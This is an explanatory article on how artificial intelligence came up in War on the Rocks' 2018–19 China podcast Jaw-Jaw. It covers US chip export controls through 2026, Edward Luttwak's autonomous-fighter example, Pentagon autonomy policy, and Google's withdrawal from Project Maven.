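# Artificial intelligence and emerging technology on Jaw-Jaw, the War on the Rocks podcast

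## What Jaw-Jaw was and where AI comes up in it

*Jaw-Jaw* was a podcast about China that War on the Rocks, an American national security website, published from November 2018 to June 2019. Its host, Brad Carson, a former congressman and Pentagon official, interviewed a different scholar or analyst in each episode. The podcast's feed lists 14 interviews. Artificial intelligence (AI) comes up in conversations about Xi Jinping, trade or Chinese strategy, often in only one question and answer. No interview is about AI or autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action.

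The title comes from a line that War on the Rocks credits to Winston Churchill: "To jaw-jaw is always better than to war-war." The plan was for several seasons, each on a different geopolitical problem, starting with China, but the feed has no second season.

Carson came to AI as a defence generalist. He served in the House of Representatives from 2001 to 2005, then under President Obama as undersecretary of the Army and later acting undersecretary of defense for personnel and readiness. By the time of the podcast, he taught public policy at the University of Virginia.

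War on the Rocks released a trailer for *Jaw-Jaw* on 8 November 2018 and the first interview five days later. New interviews followed every two weeks, apart from two gaps of four weeks. Apple lists the last eight at 45 minutes to an hour. Carson, the host, had usually read the guest's latest book or report, and he closed by asking for two or three reading recommendations. The most common was Elizabeth Economy's *The Third Revolution*, a study of China under Xi, which appears in the show notes for six guests besides Economy. No book in the show notes is about AI.

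The feed entries point to a transcript for every interview except the last, with Taylor Fravel. The transcripts are rough in places. The one for Rolland and Carson (2019), *The Geo-Economic Challenge of China's Belt and Road Initiative*, gives the name of Derek Scissors, who tracks Chinese investment at the American Enterprise Institute, as "Derek Caesars". The general meaning of an answer is usually clear, but the exact wording may be inaccurate.

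### The fourteen interviews

| Date | Guest | Main subject | AI and other new technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 Nov 2018 | Dean Cheng, Heritage Foundation | Whether China is a revisionist power | Imported microprocessors, cyber theft, anti-satellite tests; no mention of AI |
| 27 Nov 2018 | Elizabeth Economy, Council on Foreign Relations | Xi Jinping's hold on power | China's AI drive, censorship and science, surveillance exports |
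| 11 Dec 2018 | David Shambaugh, George Washington University | Cycles of opening and repression | Innovation under authoritarian rule; no mention of AI |
| 8 Jan 2019 | Lyle Goldstein, Naval War College | Chinese restraint, Taiwan | None |
| 22 Jan 2019 | Ely Ratner, Center for a New American Security | American misjudgements of China | Surveillance |
| 5 Feb 2019 | Larry Diamond, Hoover Institution | Chinese influence in American institutions | Technology transfer, in passing; no mention of AI |
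| 19 Feb 2019 | Edward Luttwak, strategist | China and the logic of strategy | AI in weapons, Google and the Pentagon |
| 5 Mar 2019 | Nadège Rolland, National Bureau of Asian Research | The Belt and Road Initiative | Foreign data as a help to Chinese AI |
| 19 Mar 2019 | Aaron Friedberg, Princeton University | China's ambitions and American policy | AI chips, export controls, Huawei, research ties |
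| 16 Apr 2019 | Melanie Hart, Center for American Progress | Global governance and competition | Quantum research |
| 30 Apr 2019 | David Kang, University of Southern California | Whether East Asia fears China | None in the published summary |
| 14 May 2019 | Minxin Pei, Claremont McKenna College | A "cold war lite", corruption | None in the published summary |
| 28 May 2019 | Peter Mattis, Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation | Intentions of the Communist Party | None in the published summary |
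| 11 Jun 2019 | Taylor Fravel, Massachusetts Institute of Technology | How China's armed forces plan for war | None in the published summary |

The summaries of the last four interviews don't mention AI, which is weak evidence that it didn't come up. Each is a few sentences long, and the summaries of the Economy, Rolland and Friedberg episodes don't mention AI either, although Carson asked all three guests about it.

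Carson was the one who brought up AI in those three conversations. Economy later used the term once, in a list of industries that Beijing favours. Rolland answered his question in terms of data and algorithms. In *Aaron Friedberg on Asking the Right Questions About Chinese Ambitions*, Carson asked about the chips behind "all this AI that we worry about", and Friedberg replied about semiconductors for phones and computers. The guests were experts on Chinese politics and strategy, so they said much more about the Chinese state than about how AI works or what it requires.

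### The policy background

The interviews came while the US government was revising its official view of China. The National Security Strategy of December 2017 called China a "revisionist" power (Cavanna 2019), meaning one that wants to change the international order. A month later, the Pentagon's National Defense Strategy put competition with China and Russia ahead of terrorism. Carson opened the series by asking Cheng, in *China is a Funny Sort of Revisionist Power*, whether the label fitted. In *Vicious Cycle* (2018), Shambaugh, who called himself no great fan of the Trump administration, gave it credit for saying openly that the United States and China were competitors, but said he had not yet seen much evidence of a full strategy.

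Technology was a large part of the competition. In 2015 the Chinese government launched Made in China 2025, a plan to build up Chinese producers in ten advanced industries. In July 2017 it added a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Training and running AI models takes specialised processors, or AI chips, and the leading designers, such as Nvidia, were American. This gave the United States possible leverage over Chinese AI through export controls, the rules that forbid the sale of certain goods and technology abroad or require a licence for it. In 2018 Congress strengthened those rules and widened the powers of CFIUS, the government committee that reviews foreign purchases of American companies for security risks.

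### Could a censored country lead in AI?

In *Will Xi's Third Revolution Last?* (2018), Carson raised a common American worry with Economy, that China had a huge government initiative in AI and seemed likely to overtake the United States in technical fields. Yet Economy's book described a censorship system that kept Chinese scientists off Google Scholar, the search engine for academic papers. Economy agreed that this did real harm. Chinese scientists complained that their graduate students could not find the best foreign research in time. She said the leadership would tolerate a great deal of waste and inefficiency to protect itself ideologically and shield its companies from outside competition.

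The argument is sound, but it is probably weaker for AI than for most sciences. AI researchers post much of their work online for free, often with the code, and a student who cannot reach one search engine can find it in other ways.

Economy's second argument was that China had done well at innovation but less well at invention, a distinction she took from Gary Rieschel, a long-time investor in Chinese start-ups. Invention means a breakthrough that transforms an industry, while innovation means cutting costs, improving supply chains and scaling up production quickly. Carson read out figures from her book. China paid $21 billion for the use of foreign intellectual property and earned $887 million from its own, while the United States earned about $130 billion a year, roughly 150 times China's earnings. Economy thought this a truer measure than the patent counts often reported in American newspapers,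 since many of the Chinese patents were poor. Chinese science also rewarded the number of papers over their quality.

Carson said the book had made him doubt that China would ever reach the forefront of breakthrough science, and Economy called that "roughly right". The inference is weaker than it sounds, because licence fees are paid for inventions that are already some years old, which makes them a poor guide to who will do well in a new field. They also don't capture most work in AI, where companies tend to either publish their methods or keep them secret.

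Economy's example also supports the opposite view. She said China had no electric car to match a Tesla, but it had some 300 models and the largest market and output in the world. A country in that position has hardly lost the industry. If the economic and military weight of AI comes from cheap and widespread use, China could do very well without any inventions in Rieschel's sense. Economy warned against complacency and wanted the United States to keep investing in research, including its national laboratories. She also thought China was getting better at protecting intellectual property, now that its companies had some worth protecting, which would remove one of the obstacles the sceptical case relies on.

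She named AI as one of the ten industries in Made in China 2025. AI is not one of the plan's ten headings and belongs under information technology and robotics, but her point was about how China favours its own firms. In Sichuan province, she said, the authorities had told hospitals to buy Chinese medical devices or lose their place in the insurance programme. She expected foreign firms in the other favoured industries to be treated the same way, and she was ready to close markets to Chinese firms in response.

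Shambaugh did not mention AI, but he made the most sweeping version of the sceptical argument. Citing World Bank data, he said that 101 countries rose to middle income between 1960 and 2012, and only 12 went on to become rich. All 12 had democracy and innovation, and he thought democracy made the innovation possible. He therefore argued that China would not innovate without some political liberalisation, and would stagnate in relative terms as a result.

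Shambaugh's sample is a problem for his argument. South Korea and Taiwan, two of the usual success stories, achieved much of their rise under authoritarian governments, and he had to count Singapore as a variety of democracy. He also conceded that companies in and around Shenzhen were innovating with some success under Xi, without the liberalisation his argument calls for. Shenzhen may be an exception that will fade, or it could equally be a sign that firms need less political freedom than Shambaugh supposed. The interview doesn't settle which.

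### Data from the Belt and Road

The Belt and Road Initiative is China's programme of building and financing infrastructure abroad, best known for its railways and ports. Carson asked Rolland how investments in Kazakhstan or Uzbekistan would help China move into AI. She replied that the programme also included fibre-optic networks and the software that runs on them. She said that access to developing countries' digital networks would bring their data to China, where it would help with "all those algorithms". Someone had told her that data was the new oil. She added that she was no technician and could not explain the details.

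The idea has a basis, because AI systems learn from examples and more examples generally help. But laying a cable does not give a company usable records of what passes through it, because encryption hides much of the traffic. Data also has to suit the task. Phone records from Central Asia would do little for a system that reads medical scans or flies a drone. The argument works better for Chinese companies that run a service, such as a payment app or a network of street cameras, and see its data directly. Rolland gave no example of either, and her answer is best taken as a hypothesis about Chinese motives.

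Her broader account of those motives is more convincing. China's state-owned builders had run out of useful things to build at home, and projects abroad kept their workers employed. Meanwhile, the government was pushing into high technology through separate programmes such as Made in China 2025. In her view, the Belt and Road gives China time and markets while it develops more advanced technology, whether or not the projects bring back much data.

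### Surveillance, Huawei and research ties

Economy and Carson also discussed the surveillance systems that China was already selling abroad. Economy said China was selling them to officials in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia, and training those officials to manage the media, dissent and the internet. Ecuador had adopted a system from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, "wholesale". She did not say how much of this equipment used AI. She worried that China was exporting a way of governing along with the tools, and she wanted the United States and its allies to offer other countries something better.

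Diamond touched on technology only briefly in *How Chinese Sharp Power Takes Aim at American Democracy* (2019). He called for a stronger CFIUS and better precautions against illicit technology transfer, and he spoke of an "Orwellian surveillance state" while recommending Economy's book. Goldstein discussed how the United States and China might go to war over Taiwan or Vietnam in *Rethinking Our Assumptions About Chinese Aggression* (2019), but did not mention AI, drones or cyber attacks.

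Friedberg had the most to say about what Washington should do. Carson told him that the China scholars on the podcast were surprisingly pessimistic about China, and asked whether the United States might simply wait. Friedberg thought that would be unwise. Many of the same people had been optimists ten years earlier, and although he doubted that authoritarian rule and a market economy could coexist forever, he thought they might do so for decades.

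He expected the two economies to keep separating, led by high technology, but did not foresee a complete break without some kind of confrontation. He thought China had started the process with cyber security laws and restrictions on Western companies. The United States responded in part by campaigning to persuade other governments not to let Huawei build large parts of their networks. It also barred staff at the US national laboratories from joining some of the Chinese programmes that recruited experts in key technologies.

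Universities were a harder case. Friedberg saw little reason to worry about Chinese undergraduates, and he hoped that time in America would influence some of them for the better. He worried about joint research with military uses. He said visiting Chinese professors in Australia had hidden from their colleagues that they were officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. He wanted more caution in fields with "strategic implications".

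That test is fairly easy to apply to jet engines, which Friedberg had mentioned earlier as a target of Chinese espionage. It is much harder with AI, because the same image-recognition research can serve a phone camera, a hospital scanner or a military drone.

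## Should the United States cut China off from AI chips?

Research is hard to keep inside one country. Chips are easier to control because they are physical goods that a government can stop at a port, and only a few companies can make the best ones. A chip cut-off would mean refusing to let China buy advanced chips or the machines that make them. In early 2019 Carson asked Ely Ratner, Edward Luttwak and Melanie Hart nearly the same question: if Chinese AI runs on American chips, why does the United States keep selling them? Nobody had tried a cut-off against a whole country's AI industry, so the conversations kept returning to a single company, ZTE.

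### The ZTE ban

ZTE, China's second-largest maker of telecommunications equipment, supplied Iran and North Korea in breach of American export law and settled the case in March 2017. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, put the combined penalty at a record $1.19 billion in its *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation* (2018). ZTE paid $892 million of it, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2018). The settlement also included a suspended ban on American supplies, which would take effect if ZTE broke the terms. The bureau activated the ban on 15 April 2018 after finding that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees responsible.

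The ban stopped American companies from selling ZTE even ordinary off-the-shelf parts and commercial software, not just advanced processors. *ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement Agreement* (2018), a note from the law firm Wiley, reports that this threatened to put ZTE out of business. Within a month the company had stopped most of its operations. President Trump then said publicly that he wanted to help it recover. In June the Bureau of Industry and Security agreed to new terms that gave ZTE 60 days to pay another $1 billion and 90 days to place $400 million in escrow at an American bank. The ban ended on 13 July, just under three months after it began. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche of $1.4 Billion* (2018) calls the penalties the harshest ever imposed in such a case.

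Dean Cheng discussed the ban in the first War on the Rocks interview, four months later. He thought ZTE's vulnerability had surprised a lot of people, perhaps including the Chinese. He wanted the government to find out how much Chinese companies relied on Western imports and how much the West relied on Chinese companies. Made in China 2025 was supposed to reduce China's dependence, but in the meantime it was "something that we should understand better".

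Carson wondered whether Trump had found the "secret sauce" of relations with China. Cheng said it was possible. He argued that economic pressure was better than losing lives, and that countries rarely respond to it with military force. But he thought it needed to be combined with diplomacy and some military moves, and he had seen too little diplomacy. He also wanted the pressure to be targeted, with scrutiny and even sanctions for companies that had profited from stolen technology and none for those that had not.

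### Ratner, Luttwak and Hart

Before he interviewed Ratner, Carson had attended an AI conference where some people said that the United States could probably stop the Chinese AI industry "tomorrow". He told Ratner that the Chinese were terrific at AI but used semiconductors "all produced here by American companies", with no export controls on them. That was only partly right, because American companies designed the leading AI chips but a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactured most of them. A cut-off would therefore depend on factories outside the United States.

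Ratner, the War on the Rocks guest on 22 January, did not want to cut China off. He said that punishing ZTE, which had knowingly broken the law, or other Chinese firms that gained from illegal or clearly unfair practices was a separate question from whether China's economy should grow. He thought the United States should welcome the growth of Chinese firms that followed the rules. His priorities were American innovation and investment, then alliances, then competition for influence in the undecided countries of Asia and elsewhere. He thought the strategy might include some defensive measures but should not focus on controlling Chinese power.

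Carson had asked two questions at once, whether to curb China's growth and whether to stop selling it the chips behind a possible threat. Ratner answered the first well but did not address the second. A government can welcome a richer China and still refuse to sell it a processor with military uses, much as it refuses to sell missiles to countries it is glad to trade with. Ratner later ran Indo-Pacific policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, whose administration imposed the first broad controls on AI chips. He could have taken that job without changing his mind, since the administration presented those controls as narrow and military.

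Luttwak gave the most detailed account of why China was vulnerable. In the War on the Rocks interview of 19 February, he said that China could not produce a competitive chip. The designs depended on foreign intellectual property, which he said was controlled either by the United States or by Arm, a company in Cambridge, England, that licenses its basic processor designs to other firms. China also could not manufacture the most advanced chips, so it needed TSMC or one of the few other firms working at 7 nanometres, then the newest generation of manufacturing. TSMC, he said, "totally depends on American machinery".

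The lower layers are harder to replace. Luttwak exaggerated China's weakness in design. Huawei had announced its own AI processors four months before the interview, although it relied on TSMC to make the advanced one. He was more accurate about the machinery, but he left out the Dutch and Japanese companies that supply some of the most important tools. The United States had a strong position in the supply chain but needed allies to make full use of it.

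Despite all this, Luttwak answered "No, no, no" when Carson asked about export controls on such chips, and turned to ZTE. He thought Trump's retreat from the ban on the company was not necessarily a mistake, because the ban had been a demonstration. He said the United States should show its power but not shut the Chinese down completely "unless they fail to respond to the messages". When Carson pressed him on why America was enabling Chinese AI by selling it chips, Luttwak began "We should not", broke off, and moved on to espionage. He seems to have been less settled on the point than his earlier answers suggest.

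He had little evidence that the message got through. He said that the Chinese "immediately started complying", and that people in China had begun to think their leaders overconfident, though he told Carson not to ask him to back the second claim with "even ten cents". ZTE certainly complied, but it had no choice, so its compliance says little about the Chinese government. The government's public response suggested that the message had not got through. In May 2018, with the ban still in force, Xi told an audience of Chinese scientists that the country could not get core technologies by asking, buying or begging for them. Luttwak also remembered ZTE's shares collapsing the day after the announcement, but the company suspended trading for two months, and the shares plunged when it resumed.

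Luttwak thought the Chinese leadership had a way round the problem in 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks. With a fast enough connection, a phone could be little more than a screen, while a supercomputer in China did the computing. China's inability to make good processors would then no longer matter, at least inside the phone. He allowed that this "may even be true". But it is a flawed way round a chip cut-off, because the supercomputer needs chips too. Moving the work out of the phone replaces many small processors with fewer, very powerful ones, the kind that the United States later restricted.

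In the War on the Rocks interview of 16 April, Carson asked Hart whether quantum technology was another case of America "feeding the beast", like the Nvidia and AMD chips behind Chinese AI. Hart said that China had an "of-this-moment" dependence on particular American corporations for semiconductors, and "we can cut that off". She said that quantum research, however, was knowledge that scientists exchanged all over the world, so there was no supply to stop, and she doubted that the United States should try.

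She did not say whether the United States should cut off the chips. Most of her interview was about investing in research, education and infrastructure at home, and she warned against betting that the Communist Party would fail to fix its weaknesses. Neither she nor Carson applied her distinction to AI, which falls on both sides of it. The processors are components that a supplier can withhold, but the methods for training models are largely shared knowledge, and a company with good methods can do more with fewer chips.

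### Changing behaviour or slowing progress

Most of the disagreement is about the purpose of a cut-off. Luttwak wanted to change China's behaviour, so the supply had to be restored when China responded, or China would have no reason to respond. The people at Carson's conference wanted to stop an industry, which requires keeping the supply cut off whatever China does. Ratner rejected the aim of slowing China's economy and reserved punishment for lawbreakers. None of the three defended the position Carson kept putting to them, a lasting refusal to sell chips in order to hold back Chinese AI.

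A government that tries to do both will probably do both badly. Each threat gives Chinese companies a reason to stockpile chips and buy from local suppliers, which they can then do during the next reprieve. The usual objection to chip controls is that they speed up the substitution they are meant to prevent. None of the guests addressed this objection directly. Hart's "of-this-moment" implied that the dependence would eventually end, while Luttwak thought that 20 years of failed attempts to make a chip had "a meaning".

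The objection has merit, but China was committed to replacing foreign chips before the ZTE ban, as Made in China 2025 shows. The controls can only have changed how quickly it does so. Controls on chips give Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia, while controls on manufacturing equipment make it harder for the chipmakers to supply those customers. Which effect is larger depends on how well the equipment controls work, so a ban on chips alone is more likely to backfire than one that also covers equipment.

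### The controls since 2019

Luttwak had said that Trump could do to Huawei what he did to ZTE. Three months after the interview, the administration restricted American sales to Huawei, and in 2020 it barred foreign factories from using American equipment to make Huawei's chips. TSMC stopped supplying the company. Foreign factories' use of American equipment gave the United States the power Luttwak had described, but the restrictions stayed in place, so they were no longer a signal in his sense.

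The Biden administration extended the approach from single companies to the whole country. In October 2022 it began to require licences for selling certain advanced chips to China, as ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) recounts, and it restricted the equipment for making them. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the aim was to limit China's ability to obtain technologies "to modernize its military capabilities". China could not regain access to the chips by changing its behaviour. The policy was meant to slow China down for military reasons and did not set out to hold back its economy as such.

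Nvidia responded by designing slightly weaker chips for China that fell within the limits. The bureau then tightened the rules, effective November 2023, to cover those chips, and kept the licensing requirement for all of China. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes the changes as an effort to close loopholes in the buying and making of high-end chips. Nvidia then designed an even weaker chip, the H20.

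Under Trump's second administration, the controls became part of a wider negotiation. Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the government stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. The ZTE ban had lasted about as long, but this time China had something to bargain with. It had restricted exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets for cars and weapons, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the return of the H20 to a deal over magnets. The West's reliance on these exports partly answers Cheng's question about how far it depended on Chinese companies.

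In December 2025 Trump went further and said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much stronger chip, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* put this into effect in January 2026. Officials had previously refused licences for such chips by default, but would now judge each application on its merits. Sales of the most advanced American chips remained banned.

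The US government approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and then the Chinese government restricted the imports. This would have surprised everyone in the 2019 conversations. China wanted to reduce its dependence on American technology, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. In November 2026, about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, and several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but on 17 November it told investors, without explaining why, that it was no longer shipping them.

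Carson had assumed that only the United States would want to stop the trade. But in 2026 the Chinese government held back Nvidia chips that Chinese companies wanted, even though their demand for computing power was growing. That fits the argument that controls push China towards substitutes, since China has lost its supply twice and has good reason to distrust a third offer. It is also evidence that the substitutes are still inferior or too few, because the government would have little need to keep Nvidia's chips out if Chinese ones were as good and as plentiful.

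### Chinese chips and Chinese models

Luttwak's claim that China could not make advanced chips held true for about four years. In August 2023 Huawei began selling a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer. TSMC had reached that level in 2018 and had since advanced two generations, so China had met the standard Luttwak named but was still well behind the leader.

Quantity is also a problem. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Some outside estimates were much higher, and Kessler had reason to prefer a low number because he was defending the controls. By his figure, the stock of H200s in Hong Kong was three times Huawei's output for 2025.

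China trails the United States by much less in AI models than in chips. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to OpenAI's best public one. It had trained the underlying model on about 2,000 H800s, one of the chips that Nvidia designed to fit the 2022 limits and that the 2023 rules banned. Chinese models have generally trailed the best American ones by months rather than years. Hart's distinction helps explain this, because Chinese researchers could read published methods and improve on them whether or not they could buy the newest processors.

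Chinese companies could still use stockpiled, smuggled and rented chips, as well as legal ones made for their market. Nobody has seen what a full cut-off would do, so it would be hasty to conclude that the controls failed. The controls may also affect how many people and companies can use a model more than how good the best model is. But the record does count against the idea that the United States could have stopped Chinese AI "tomorrow". ZTE needed a constant supply of parts to have anything to sell, whereas an AI company can run the processors it has already bought for years, so a cut-off limits its growth long before it stops its work.

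### The rules in late 2026

Renting has become one of the main weaknesses in the controls, because a Chinese company can use American chips in a data centre in Malaysia without importing any. This is nearly the reverse of Luttwak's picture of 5G, since the user is in China and the powerful computer is abroad. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that the licensing requirement has covered sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China since November 2023, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters of this in May. But a foreign company that isn't Chinese-owned could still buy the chips and rent them to Chinese users.

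The bureau tried to close that gap on 16 November 2026. A new rule requires overseas data centres that serve companies from China and certain other countries to identify their end users, according to the Associated Press report *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (ABC News, 2026). American companies also need new licences to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of diversion. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that companies with sales already under way have 90 days to get the licences.

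The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms and that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to ABC News, Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held off on restricting the company to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, the government was lenient about a suspected breach of its own controls to protect a trade truce, which seems inconsistent with a policy of slowing China's military. Some members of Congress want to limit that discretion. The House has passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, and bills in the Senate would let Congress review licences, have the Commerce Department track chips, and press the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking equipment. The equipment limits would do the most to slow the development of Chinese substitutes.

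Carson is now president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group that lobbies on AI policy and has supported tighter controls on advanced chips for China. On this question, that puts him closer to the people at the 2019 conference than to any of the three guests he asked.

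## Edward Luttwak on AI in weapons and Google's duty to the Pentagon

Besides wanting to use America's lead in chips against China, Luttwak said in the same War on the Rocks interview that AI was already good enough for some weapons, and that only the "flat-out refusal of the military" kept it out of them. His example was a fighter that picks its own target. This was the closest *Jaw-Jaw* came to discussing autonomous weapons, though neither he nor Carson used the term.

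### The F-35 example

The F-35, an American fighter, has a display inside the pilot's helmet. When the pilot looks at an enemy aircraft, the seeker in the missile's nose turns to face it. The pilot can then fire without first turning the whole aircraft, which Luttwak said saves three seconds. But the pilot still takes about two seconds to focus on the target. Luttwak called this delay "latency" and asked why anyone had to be inside the helmet at all. He suggested that software could spot the other aircraft, an electronic check could rule out a friendly one, and simple image recognition could do the rest before "the missile goes".

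He presented this as the next step after the helmet, but the helmet helps a pilot aim at an aircraft the pilot has already decided to attack, while the software would make that decision itself. A pilot uses those two seconds partly to judge whether the other aircraft is hostile and whether to shoot at it now, so removing the delay also removes that judgement.

The electronic check is weaker than Luttwak implied. An "identification friend or foe" system sends a coded signal, and a friendly aircraft with a working transponder sends back the right reply. An aircraft that does not reply could be an enemy, an airliner or a friendly aircraft with a fault. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The battery's computer had misidentified the jet as an anti-radar missile, and the jet did not answer the identification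 signal. Soldiers made the final decision, but they had about a minute, which suggests that leaving the decision to a person gives little protection if that person has no time to check the target.

Luttwak thought image recognition would be easy because there are only so many kinds of aircraft. He had a point, since the sky is much simpler than a street. But an aircraft's type doesn't always show which country it belongs to. China and India both fly versions of Russian Sukhoi fighters. Modern fighters also often shoot from so far away that they have only a radar signal from the target, not a picture.

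Correctly identifying an aircraft is not enough to decide whether to fire. American and Chinese aircraft regularly meet over the South China Sea in peacetime, and a jet that fired at every Chinese fighter it recognised could start a war. The example works best once a war has begun and few other aircraft are nearby. A commander could then decide in advance to treat any unidentified fighter in a certain area as an enemy, and the software would act on that decision.

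Luttwak was right about speed. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held simulated dogfights in which a program from a small company, Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot all five times. But the simulation gave the program its opponent's exact position, so it never had to find or identify anyone.

### What the Pentagon's rules require

The Pentagon has had a policy on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. The version in force when Luttwak spoke, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), requires designs that let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force. The directive doesn't require a human to approve every shot, though people often assume it does. The 2023 version kept the phrase about human judgment, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for missing a chance to clarify it.

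The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon can select its own, while a semi-autonomous one engages only individual targets, or a "specific target group", that an operator has selected. Such a group could be a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not all aircraft of a given model.

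By this test the F-35 with its helmet display is semi-autonomous, because the pilot picks the target aircraft. It would still be semi-autonomous if the pilot picked out a formation and the software chose when to fire. Luttwak's version is autonomous because it attacks whatever it recognises as hostile, and it would still be autonomous if a pilot were put back on board with the power to call off a shot.

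An autonomous weapon normally needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before use. They check, among other things, that it has passed realistic tests and will break off an attack or ask an operator if it cannot finish within the intended time and area. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as operator-supervised ones that protect a ship or base from a sudden missile attack. A fighter that shot down incoming missiles might qualify for the exemption, but one that hunted enemy fighters probably would not. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

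The rules would therefore have slowed Luttwak's fighter without forbidding it. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet had to go through the review. If so, the review is unlikely to have kept AI out. It also means nobody had brought forward a weapon like Luttwak's, unless it had a waiver, which fits his view that the services didn't want one.

### Was the military refusing AI?

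Luttwak said the armed forces had become "some sort of historic preservation society" for equipment. The Air Force was designing a bomber around two pilots, although its job was to fly from A to B and drop bombs. The Navy had spent $13 billion on the aircraft carrier Ford, up from $7 billion for the previous carrier. He attributed $5 billion of the increase to an electromagnetic catapult that was little better than a steam one. An Israeli division in Lebanon relied on drones in 1982, but the only drones American forces had in the Gulf War nine years later were ones they had bought from Israel.

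These examples are good evidence of attachment to traditional equipment, but neither a catapult nor a remotely piloted drone is AI. The catapult also explains only part of the Ford's cost, since the ship has new reactors, radar and weapons lifts. The story about drones was nearly 30 years old, and by 2019 the United States was flying hundreds of large armed ones. The Navy had also long accepted some autonomy. Since 1980 its ships have carried the Phalanx, a gun that can find and shoot down incoming missiles by itself once a sailor switches it to automatic.

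Carson, who had served in the Obama Pentagon, objected that it had been very interested in AI as part of its "third offset" strategy. The strategy aimed to make up for the growing strength of China and Russia with better technology, especially AI and autonomous systems. The first two offsets, nuclear weapons and then precision-guided weapons, had been meant to counter the larger Soviet forces. Carson conceded that Air Force and Navy pilots might resist. Luttwak responded by citing the cost of the Ford and did not address the third offset.

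Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to analyse drone footage with AI, is a bigger problem for Luttwak's claim that the military flatly refuses AI. Earlier in the interview, he himself complained that Google had pulled out of the project.

He could have argued more convincingly that the Pentagon was better at announcing new technology than at buying it. In 2023 it promised to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within two years, but it had only hundreds by the deadline. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth is now trying a larger reorganisation. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring military drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It is to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), although Congress must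 authorise a new command of this kind.

Hegseth's reasoning is close to Luttwak's. He named the project after the Battle of Agincourt, where English archers with longbows defeated a larger French army in armour, and argued that cheap, mass-produced drones could similarly defeat expensive older weapons. Vincent points out that France later won the war. The plans support Luttwak's complaint about slow adoption and costly equipment. But the command's mission is to build and sustain unmanned forces, and a human can still choose an unmanned aircraft's targets.

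### Two views of the Chinese military

After the F-35 example, Luttwak said that "the Chinese idea is that they will actually implement it". He later said he did not believe China's armed forces would use AI better than America's, because they wanted to copy American forces. He compared the aircraft carriers China had built to temples at which its forces now worshipped.

Both statements can be true if the first is about China's plans and the second about its likely performance, but that reading weakens his warning. A Chinese leadership determined to use AI should gain an advantage if military reluctance is the only thing holding the technology back. But if the PLA is too imitative to use it, the United States has less reason to hurry. Luttwak seems to have preferred this second view by the end, when he said that America should innovate to "brush them off more easily".

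China has since provided evidence for both. In November 2025 it commissioned its third carrier, the Fujian, which has electromagnetic catapults, the feature he mocked on the Ford. Two months earlier it had displayed uncrewed combat aircraft at a parade in Beijing. The parade is poor evidence of how well those aircraft work, and China hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so his prediction about its use of AI remains untested.

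### Google, Maven and the censored search engine

Luttwak sounded angriest about Google. He said that in a single month the company had refused to cooperate with the Pentagon, cancelled Project Maven and announced a search engine that would satisfy Chinese censors, and that "they should have got punished for it".

Google had been supplying the Pentagon's Project Maven with software that identified objects in drone video. In the spring of 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter opposing the work, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons but allowed military work in cyber security, training and recruitment. Google could not cancel Maven itself, which continued with other companies, and its own contract still had about a month to run when the interview came out.

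Google never announced the search engine either. The news site The Intercept revealed it that August, two months after the Maven decision. Google called it an experiment, never launched it, and told Congress in July 2019 that it had dropped the project.

Luttwak still had a reasonable complaint. Google's executives had given up work for their own country's armed forces on ethical grounds while preparing a search engine that would help an authoritarian government hide information from its citizens. It is hard to think of a principle that would allow the search engine but forbid the military work. But Google could remove the inconsistency by dropping the search engine, as it later did, without going back to Maven.

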